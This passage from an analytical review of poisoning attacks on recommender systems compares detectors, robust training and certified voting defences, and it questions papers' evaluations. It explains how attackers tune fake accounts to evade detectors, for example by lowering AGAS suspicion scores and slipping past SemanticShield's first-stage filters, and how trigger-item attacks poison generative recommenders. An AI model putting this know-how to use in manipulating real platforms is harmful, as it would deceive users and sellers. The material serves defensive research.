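| GAGE | 47%, 83%, 87% | 0%, 70%, 87% | 0.4–30% |
| DGA-MFCA | 100%, 100%, 0% | 15%, 93%, 95% | 0–27% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92%, 92%, 95% | 92%, 76%, 78% | 0.7–2.4% |
| SemanticShield | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 98%, 100% | 0.03–0.5% |

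The four older detectors caught more of PoisonRec's accounts than CLeaR's in seven of twelve comparisons, and fewer in two. But detection depended as much on the dataset as on the attack. DGA-MFCA caught every PoisonRec account in the film data and none in the clothing data.

SemanticShield had trained on examples of all six attacks, while Llama had no such training. SemanticShield was also tested on two attacks that were not in its training data. It caught 97 to 100% of the fakes from GOAT, the GAN attack described earlier, and 98 to 100% of those from FedRecAttack, which targets recommenders that train across users' devices. It flagged at most 0.5% of honest users both times. With 1% fakes, that means flagging up to about one honest user for every two fakes.

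These are the best detection results in the literature covered here, but the tests may have been easy. Every fake account had the same number of interactions, equal to the average for real users. Real profiles vary widely in length, so SemanticShield could have learned to recognize that one length, which would also help it detect unseen attacks. The tests also seem to have used only 60 fakes each, since nearly all the detection rates are multiples of one sixtieth. A detector that catches 95% of fakes on average would still catch all 60 in about one test in twenty.

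Training a defense on an attack doesn't always help it resist that attack. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested GraphRfi, a recommender with a built-in detector, after training it on random attacks. On the Gowalla dataset, GraphRfi reduced the hit ratio of Tang and colleagues' gradient attack from 0.25% to 0.21%, but the random attack's hit ratio was slightly higher with GraphRfi than without it. These results seem to conflict with the paper's conclusion that GraphRfi works well against random attacks and less well against others.

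Qiao and colleagues compared profiles from AUSH, CLeaR and their own diffusion attack using measures that need no labelled fakes. AUSH's fake users clustered tightly, while CLeaR's lay apart from the real users. The centre of CLeaR's group was 0.28 from that of the real users, compared with 0.20 for the diffusion attack. A platform that doesn't know which attack to expect therefore needs to search both for outliers, which suits CLeaR's profiles, and for dense groups, which suits AUSH's.

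### Reducing a suspect's influence

False alarms do less harm if the platform keeps suspicious accounts but gives their ratings less weight. GraphRfi trains its recommender and detector together and multiplies each rating's squared error by the estimated probability that the user is honest:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{(u,i)}P(u\ \text{honest})\,\big(\hat r_{ui}-r_{ui}\big)^2+\lambda L_{\text{detect}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings, and $L_{\text{detect}}$ penalizes detector predictions that differ from the labels. In the earlier film example with fixed user factors, a fake rating of 2 raised the film's factor from 0.375 to 0.70. If the account has a 10% chance of being honest, its rating gets a tenth of the weight and the factor rises only to $(1.5+0.2)/(1+3+0.1)=0.41$.

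GraphRfi's ability to detect fake accounts depends on accurate labels. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tracked fake accounts that the platform had wrongly labelled as normal. As training went on, GraphRfi rated these accounts as less and less suspicious, until their scores were close to those of honest users.

PDR reduces the effect of wrong labels by treating labels as uncertain. An account labelled normal starts with a 20% probability of being fake. If the detector later estimates that probability at, for example, 90%, PDR moves the starting estimate a twentieth of the way towards 90%, to 23.5%. It can keep making this correction as training continues.

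Lai and colleagues tested PDR against their own gradient attack, MetaC, and against Huang and colleagues' attack. The table gives HR@10 on matrix factorization with 1% fake accounts, 30% of them correctly labelled. "Fixed labels" uses the same kind of detector but treats the labels as correct.

| Data and attack | No attack | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, Huang and colleagues | 21.4% | 30.2% | 26.5% | 25.2% |
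| Yelp, MetaC | 21.4% | 70.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon films, Huang and colleagues | 18.3% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 20.0% |
| Amazon films, MetaC | 18.3% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.9% |

PDR removed most of MetaC's effect on Yelp, but fixed labels removed nearly as much. On the Amazon data, MetaC kept 84% of its gain. The Amazon labels are doubtful because Lai and colleagues counted reviewers as fake if other customers had found their reviews unhelpful, which labelled half of all users as fake. The HR@10 of 18% before the attack is also implausibly high for random items from a catalogue of 71,187, so the ranking may have covered only a small sample of the catalogue.

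### Training against a shifted model

Adversarial training makes no attempt to identify fakes. It trains the user and item vectors to give good recommendations even after a small, harmful shift:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\delta)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the shift $\delta$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that worsens recommendations most, and the outer minimization adjusts the vectors to withstand it. Each training step approximates $\delta$ as SharpAP does, by moving the vectors a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient, and then updates the original vectors to reduce both losses.

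Suppose a user's vector is the single number 1, a film she likes has 0.6 and one she has never seen has 0.4. If the shift lowers the first film's number by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.1, the two films tie at 0.5. Training therefore widens the gap, which may stop fake accounts that move the vectors by a similar amount from reversing the order.

Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) introduced this method to recommenders in 2018. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried to explain mathematically why it helps. They analysed a simplified recommender with one item, which each user likes or dislikes, and compared one more round of adversarial training with one more round of ordinary training. They proved that the probability of error is lower after the adversarial round, with or without fake users, if $\epsilon$ is small enough relative to the length of the user's vector and users with the same opinion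 have similar vectors.

The proof explains less about adversarial training than it seems to, because it still applies when $\epsilon$ is almost zero. In that case, the second loss is just $\lambda$ times the first, and adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with a larger step. Part of its advantage therefore comes from learning faster.

The analysis also suggests that users with longer vectors can tolerate larger shifts. Zhang, Cao and colleagues' own method, PamaCF, therefore sets a separate limit for each user:

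$$\epsilon_u=\frac{\rho}{1+e^{-(\|p_u\|-m)/m}}$$

where $m$ is the average length of the users' vectors and $\rho$ sets the overall scale. A user with an average vector gets a limit of $0.5\rho$, and one whose vector is twice as long gets $0.73\rho$.

The table gives their results for matrix factorization on Gowalla. Recall@20 is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20, measured here without an attack. The other columns give the target's HR@50 under three attacks.

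| Training | Recall@20 | Random attack | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.35% | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.246% |
| GraphRfi | 10.43% | 0.159% | 0.174% | 0.206% |
| APR | 13.06% | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.261% |
| PamaCF | 13.48% | 0.070% | 0.021% | 0.079% |

Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy here. PamaCF also improved recall on the other two data sets, from 3.76% to 4.18% on Yelp and from 1.20% to 1.30% on news. These results are better than Cheng and colleagues' general warning would suggest, which is that adversarial training trades off accuracy against robustness and that the strength of the shift is hard to control.

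Protection was less consistent. APR weakened all four attacks on Yelp, but it made the random attack and Tang and colleagues' attack more successful on Gowalla. PamaCF beat the best other defence by an average of 45% according to the paper's introduction and 50% according to its results section. But even without a defence, each of these attacks put the target in the top 50 for at most 0.25% of users, so the tests don't show how well PamaCF would withstand an attack that reaches 20 or 40% of users, as some attacks on Amazon and Yelp data did.

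### Adding accounts for the defence

Cheng and colleagues consider APR's shifts to vectors a poor imitation of poisoning, because fake accounts add ratings rather than shifting vectors directly. Adversarial poisoning training, from 2021, instead adds the platform's own fake users, whose ratings are chosen to reduce the recommender's error. It uses influence functions to estimate which ratings will do this.

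In the film example, one defence account with a factor of 1 and a rating of $-1.25$ would return the film's factor from 0.70 to 0.375. But the platform would have to know which rating was fake to choose that value. If it instead reduces the error on all recorded ratings, it will raise the film's factor further, because the fake rating lifts the average from 0.5 for the three honest ratings to 0.875. The defence may therefore be weakest for obscure items, where one fake rating can shift the average this much.

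A simpler option is to change the loss. Squared error counts a three-star error nine times as heavily as a one-star error. Absolute error counts it only three times as heavily, which reduces the influence of extreme ratings. Several robust forms of matrix factorization use such losses.

### A guarantee by majority vote

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, prove a limit on the damage that holds whatever ratings the fake accounts give. With their default settings for MovieLens 100K, PORE works as follows:

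1. Draw 200 users at random and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. For each of these users, let the recommender vote for one item.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times.
4. Recommend to each user the ten items with the most votes.

The method is $(e,r)$-robust for a user if at least $r$ of the ten items stay on the list after an attacker adds up to $e$ accounts. A recommender can be affected only if its sample includes a fake account, and when there are few fake accounts, many samples include none.

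Suppose a film gets 40% of Alice's votes before the attack. After an attacker adds six accounts to the 943 real ones, about 24% of the samples that include Alice contain no fakes. The film keeps at least 40% of the votes from those samples, or 9.7% of the total. Ten other films would each need at least 9.7% to push it out of the top ten. Adding the film's own share brings the total to 107%, which is impossible, so no attack with six accounts can remove it. With seven accounts, the film's guaranteed share falls to 7.7% and the argument no longer works. PORE's theorem extends this reasoning to sets of items and allows for error in estimating the vote shares.

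Smaller samples protect against larger attacks. With 20 users per sample, the same film would survive about 75 fake accounts if it still got 40% of the votes, but votes from recommenders trained on so few people would probably be more divided. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fall to zero when a large share of accounts are fake.

PORE lost little or no accuracy. On MovieLens 100K, 33.3% of its top-ten recommendations matched held-out items, compared with 33.1% for a single item-based recommender trained on all users. On MovieLens 1M, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. PORE's main drawback is the computation it needs. On MovieLens 10M, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 recommenders because each took longer to train.

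However, the guarantee doesn't cover push attacks. Even if nine of Alice's ten items are certain to stay, the target can take the tenth place. One fake account appears in about 21% of Alice's samples and could, in the worst case, win all of those votes for the target, while the tenth item on her list can have at most 10% of the votes. Jia and colleagues leave a limit on promotion to future work. Their calculation also needs clean ratings, which a platform already under attack doesn't have.

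### Attackers who know the defence

Jia and colleagues describe other defences as part of a "cat-and-mouse game", in which researchers design a defence against existing attacks and attackers then change their profiles to evade it. A fair test therefore lets the attacker adapt to the defence, but few of the tests above do.

MetaC comes closest. Its attacker knows the recommender and all the data, and Lai and colleagues computed one version against GraphRfi, including its detector. That version promoted the target more than any other attack they tried. But in their tests of PDR on matrix factorization, they seem to have computed the MetaC profiles against the undefended recommender, so an attacker who also accounted for PDR might do better.

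Li, Zhou and colleagues tested SemanticShield against unseen attacks, but not against an attacker who knew its design. Such an attacker could avoid the language model, which checks only accounts flagged by the first stage, by creating profiles that pass both of that stage's filters. Keeping the share of unpopular items low is easy when an account promotes one obscure product among a hundred popular ones. Avoiding close similarity to every other account is harder, especially for attacks that copy real profiles.

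Mao and colleagues built a detector for their own attack, which places the target and a trigger item in the same profiles. The detector looks for this pairing. They then varied the share of fake accounts that contained both items. With only five fake accounts, the attack's success didn't rise or fall steadily with that share, so an attacker may be able to use the pairing less often without making the attack much less successful.

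AGAS adapts during the attack. For each fake account, Nguyen and colleagues compute a suspicion score:

$$0.4\,e+0.3\,h+0.3\,o$$

where $e$ is the share of extreme ratings, $h$ is 1 if the account has clearly endorsed the target and 0 otherwise, and $o$ is the share of its items that at least two other fakes have also rated. An account with 25% extreme ratings and 20% overlap that has endorsed the target scores 0.46. By removing the overlap and reducing extreme ratings to 5%, the attacker can lower this to 0.32. Nearly all of what remains comes from endorsing the target, which the attacker can delay or leave to other accounts but can't avoid altogether in a direct push attack. A sudden rise in the target's ratings could still reveal the group, so AGAS slows down or pauses when it detects one, at the cost of promoting the item more slowly.

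## How far the experiments carry over to working platforms

AGAS can slow down or pause at no cost because it runs in a simulation, whereas an attacker on a working platform pays for time, accounts and data. Wang and colleagues name knowledge, cost and invisibility as the constraints on attacking a real recommender, and most experiments relax all three. Researchers typically take an old public data set with a few thousand users, give the attacker a copy of the ratings, and allow fake accounts equal to 1 to 5% of the real ones. They retrain the recommender immediately after the attack and leave out checks on new accounts.

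### What 1% means on a large service

| Budget | MovieLens 100K (943 users) | 1 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 accounts | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05% | | 500 | 50,000 |

At one minute per registration, one person working nonstop would need almost two years to register a million accounts. At 30 clicks per account, they would also have to make 30 million clicks. Mao and colleagues note that many platforms also limit how many accounts a person can open from one device or network address.

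However, the percentage of accounts that are fake may be the wrong measure of how large an attack must be. In the earlier matrix-factorization example, three fake accounts outvoted two real ones, and they would do so whether the service had a thousand users or a hundred million. But in a larger catalogue, more items also compete for the same ten places. The number of fake accounts an attacker needs probably grows with the service, but more slowly than the number of users.

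Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested an attack on a niche, using data from Amazon's digital music store with 478,235 users. They added 100 fake accounts, equal to 0.02% of the store's users, to promote items among its blues records, a category with 3,205 items and 6,772 users. The promoted items took 43% of the places in the category's top-ten lists. The fake accounts equalled 1.5% of the category's own users, which is in line with the share of fake accounts usually used in such attacks. Niches of this size are common, with 77% of the Amazon subcategories they examined and 42% of eBay's holding fewer than 10,000 items.

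The 43% is the share of places in the recommendation lists that a whole set of targets took, not an ordinary HR@10. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues give no figure from before the attack. In a second niche, with only 40 films, the targets took 40% of the places. If there were ten targets and the lists drew only on those 40 films, the targets would get 25% by chance.

The main evidence that attacks with small budgets can work comes from Mao and colleagues' IndirectAD, which promotes a target item through a trigger item. On their four data sets, budgets of 0.1% and 0.05% of users come to between 1 and 15 fake accounts, and the gains amount to a handful of people. On data from the game store Steam, 15 accounts raised the target's HR@20 on WRMF from zero to 0.83%. The percentages are consistent with a target group of 847 users, about seven of whom would have seen the item. On MovieLens 1M, three accounts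 raised HR@20 from 5.36% to 6.51%, and a single account raised it from 5.82% to 6.20%. The two starting values should be about the same, since neither involves an attack, but they differ by more than the gain from the single account.

For a typical user, the target item stayed near the bottom of the catalogue. In one test on Amazon books, 0.36% of users had the target in their top 20 after the attack, but its average position was about 20,338th out of 20,679.

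Choosing the trigger by trying every one of those books took 3.4 hours. At that pace, searching Amazon's full catalogue, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues put at over 350 million items, would take more than six years. Trying only the 500 most popular books took eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect, so computing time needn't stop an attacker. Getting accounts is harder. Mao and colleagues warn that their results aren't direct evidence about industrial platforms, where registration costs, bot detection and checks on the timing of clicks would also hinder an attack.

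### Whose data the attacker has

Cheng and colleagues tabulate the knowledge each attack requires. All the optimization-based and GAN attacks they list need the platform's interaction data, as do LOKI and PoisonRec. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* argues that attackers can get this data through open APIs or by collecting public profiles.

An attacker is more likely to have the necessary data for some methods than for others. A surrogate model only has to learn which items go together, so it can tolerate gaps in the data. AUSH needs real users' profiles to copy, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues consider very hard to get and a privacy problem. They also object that PoisonRec requires knowing how often the platform recommended certain items within a given period, which an outsider rarely knows.

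Published data sets are easy to get but go out of date. The Amazon reviews that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used end in July 2014, and their Twitter network dates from 2009. To allow for this, Mao and colleagues gave their attacker data on only half of the users. Because they split the data by user, their test accounts for missing users but not for new products or changed tastes.

Researchers also filter the data before the attack. Mao and colleagues removed users and items with fewer than five interactions from most of their data. This would have excluded a new product with four buyers, the kind a seller would most want to promote.

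### Waiting for the platform to retrain

Attackers who learn from rewards usually have to wait for the platform to retrain after each trial, unlike those who compute all their profiles in advance. With daily retraining, KGAttack would need almost four weeks to collect its 25 rewards, and Christakopoulou and Banerjee's GAN attack would need about four months for its 126 evaluations. With weekly retraining, KGAttack would take nearly six months and the GAN attack 2.4 years.

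Slow retraining also makes the rewards harder to interpret. If an attacker adds three accounts a day and the platform retrains once a week, each reward reflects 21 accounts, and the attacker can't tell which of them helped. Clicks from real customers also affect the recommendations. If a horror film is recommended to two more of the attacker's 50 spy users in late October, the cause may be the fake profiles or real customers watching more horror films before Halloween.

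Gradient and GAN attacks have a milder version of this problem, since their profiles may be out of date by the time the platform trains on them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues simulated a recommender that keeps training as data arrive. They fed it 200,000 later ratings of Amazon books in ten batches, and the target items held between 40.5% and 44.2% of the top-ten places throughout. But they repeated the attack at every stage, with a budget of 5%, so the test doesn't show how long the effect of a single injection lasts.

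### Comparing the attacks under one protocol

Most papers compare their own attack with others on data, budgets and victims that the researchers selected themselves. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduced a software library to run attacks and defences under common conditions. The researchers kept only users and items with at least ten interactions, which left 5,950 users on MovieLens 1M, 54,632 on Yelp and 3,179 in Amazon's games store. Each table cell gives HR@10, then HR@50. WGAN is a general-purpose GAN.

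| Attack | MovieLens 1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5%, 3.0% | 1.1%, 3.8% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Random | 0.5%, 2.3% | 0.8%, 2.1% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Average | 0.2%, 1.7% | 0.5%, 1.7% | 0.9%, 4.6% |
| Bandwagon | 0.6%, 2.7% | 0.7%, 2.6% | 0.5%, 5.2% |
| Segmented | 0.7%, 2.9% | 0.6%, 1.5% | 4.0%, 6.8% |
| WGAN | 0.2%, 1.5% | 1.4%, 2.5% | 16.5%, 20.4% |
| AUSH | 0.7%, 4.3% | 1.4%, 3.9% | 5.8%, 43.9% |
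| Leg-UP | 0.9%, 2.8% | 0.7%, 1.6% | 18.5%, 22.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.8%, 4.6% | 1.9%, 4.7% | 4.4%, 42.8% |

The ranking of the attacks changes between data sets, and even between list lengths on one data set. Leg-UP has the highest HR@10 on MovieLens and in the games store, but on Yelp it left the target worse off than no attack. In the games store, AUSH and Tang and colleagues' gradient attack reach almost twice Leg-UP's HR@50. Across HR@10, HR@20, HR@50 and HR@100 on the three data sets, the gradient attack comes first in eight of twelve cases, Leg-UP in three and AUSH in one. Wang, Ye and colleagues' table contradicts their statement that the gradient attack and AUSH do best on every measure and data set.

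Leg-UP did best in most of the comparisons in its own paper, but those used only HR@10, the measure on which it also does best here. Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute its uneven results to the difficulty of training three models at once.

Some of the differences are also tiny. Leg-UP's lead over no attack on MovieLens is 26 users. When Wang, Ye and colleagues ran a detector on the MovieLens data before training, Leg-UP fell from first place to last by HR@10. In their detection tests, that detector caught only about 6% of Leg-UP's fake accounts. If it caught a similar share here, removing that few was enough to move Leg-UP from first to last, which would be a good reason not to trust the ranking.

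On Yelp, five of the eight attacks lowered the target's HR@10, possibly because the fake accounts also promote their filler items, which then compete with the target.

In this comparison, AUSH, Leg-UP and the gradient attack used 20% of the data, while the other attacks used all of it. The gradient attack still raised the hit ratio in all twelve cases, which is more impressive given that it used less data.

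These results include no reinforcement-learning attack. The closest substitute is a test by Nguyen and colleagues, in which PoisonRec did slightly better than AUSH with the same number of fake accounts. Two other libraries could support a fuller comparison. ARLib accompanies the survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024), and Cheng and colleagues have used their own library, ShillingREC, to evaluate basic attacks.

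### Evidence from live services

Researchers have attacked live sites, though with simpler methods. Xing and colleagues (2013), cited by Mao and colleagues, used forged web requests to inject fake clicks on YouTube, Google and Amazon. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues point out that the attack distorted only part of YouTube's recommender.

In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai attacked sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp with fake co-visits. A co-visitation recommender counts how many visitors viewed each pair of items, and uses the highest counts to fill lists such as "customers who viewed this item also viewed". In the simplest version, if 40 visitors viewed both a tent and a lamp, 41 fake co-visits to the tent and a stove put the stove ahead of the lamp. Yang and colleagues used constrained linear optimization to decide how to spread a limited number of fake visits over many items. Wang, Ye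 and colleagues take such experiments as proof that people can manipulate real recommenders. The experiments don't show that the learned attacks would work, because counting co-visits involves no training run for a gradient attack to differentiate through, and this attack used neither a GAN nor reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' Reverse Attack comes closer because it needs no interaction data. It builds its surrogate from recommendations that any visitor can see. The surrogate gives every item a vector and places two items close together if the site recommends one alongside the other. The attack then uses gradients to find how those vectors should move, and chooses fake clicks to match. The table shows how many of each site's top-ten recommendations the surrogate reproduced.

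| Site | Items collected | Share of the site's items | Top-ten match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 25% | 97% |
| Airbnb, New York City | 10,000 | 20% | 94% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 7.6% | 81% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | | 80% |
| Amazon, all products | 50,000 | 0.014% | 74% |
| NetEase Music | 10,000 | 0.1% | 81% (top five) |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | | 79% |

These match rates are high for an outsider, but they mostly measure how well the surrogate reproduced lists from its training data, because Zhang, Yuan and colleagues drew the test items from the same collection they had used to train it. For Manhattan, they collected 5,000 items and tested 5,000. The rates don't show how well the surrogate would predict the site's recommendations after an attack, which is what an attacker needs.

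They ran the attacks only on stored data. Against a factorization model on MovieLens 100K, Reverse Attack's targets took 2.6% of top-ten places with 1% fake accounts and 25.4% with 5%. With Li and colleagues' gradient ascent, which had full knowledge of the model and data, the targets took 4.8% and 30.6%. Reverse Attack, which had no inside knowledge, thus did somewhat worse, although the paper's introduction says that it outperforms its white-box rivals. The large difference between the two budgets also shows that a result at 5% is a poor guide to what 1% can do.

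As safeguards, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues followed the sites' published rules for automated visitors where there were any, made at most four requests a minute, and replaced item names with codes. But they had to rate films on MovieLens to see its recommendations, so a small number of artificial ratings entered a live service.

There is less evidence of criminal use. Mao and colleagues cite fake accounts that have spread misinformation on Facebook and Twitter, but no case in which the operators used gradients, a GAN or reinforcement learning to choose what the accounts did. A platform might struggle to detect these methods, since it can see the clicks but not how someone chose them.

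### Generative and federated recommenders

Large short-video platforms have begun to use generative recommenders. These represent each item as a short code and produce the next item's code piece by piece, so an attacker has to influence a sequence of predictions instead of a single score. *AlignPoison* (October 2026) tests whether fake histories can do this. The attack aims to get the target recommended to people who have just interacted with a popular trigger item, which is a narrower goal than in an ordinary push attack. Each fake history contains a few opening items, then the trigger, then the target.

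The attack favours openings that seem common and that already tend to make the clean recommender suggest the trigger. It estimates both properties from the recommender's outputs for invented histories. The next table shows how many percentage points the target's top-ten rate rises when 1% of histories are fake, counting only test histories that end in the trigger. DDSP, a 2025 attack that optimizes vectors and converts them to the nearest real items, is adapted here to choose the openings.

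| Fake histories | Industrial supplies | Office products | Short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, target | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Random items, trigger, target | 43.3 | 33.5 | 9.8 |
| DDSP's items, trigger, target | 43.9 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| AlignPoison | 52.4 | 33.9 | 23.0 |

Placing the trigger before the target, which takes no optimization, accounts for most of the effect on the two shopping data sets. DDSP's optimized openings did worse than random ones on two of the three data sets, so methods built for older recommenders don't necessarily work on newer ones. AlignPoison uses a scoring formula rather than gradients, a GAN or reinforcement learning. Its advantage is clearer at half the budget, where it gained 36.7, 21.5 and 23.2 points, compared with 22.7, 15.0 and 11.3 for the best alternatives.

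In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target was a metal clamp. For a history ending in the caliper, the clean model left the clamp out of its top 50, and the attacked model ranked it first. Most users never see such an effect. If 1% of histories end in the trigger, a rise of 36.7 points adds the target to only 0.37% of all top-ten lists. That may still suit a seller, since those users are shopping for related goods.

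The experiments used public data and recommenders built on language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and none targeted a live service. On the short-video data, attacks limited to about 100 queries worked nearly as well as attacks with unlimited queries. That many queries would be easy to make on a platform that lets outsiders submit invented histories, but on an ordinary shopping site the attacker would first have to build each history in an account.

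In a federated recommender, users' devices keep their own histories and send only model updates to a server. Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls some of the devices can send false updates directly, without finding clicks that would produce them. But the real profiles stay on other people's devices, so a GAN has little to imitate unless the attacker finds similar data elsewhere. In 2023, Wang, Ye and colleagues considered attacks on these systems still theoretical, because the models under study were too basic and companies had not yet deployed them.
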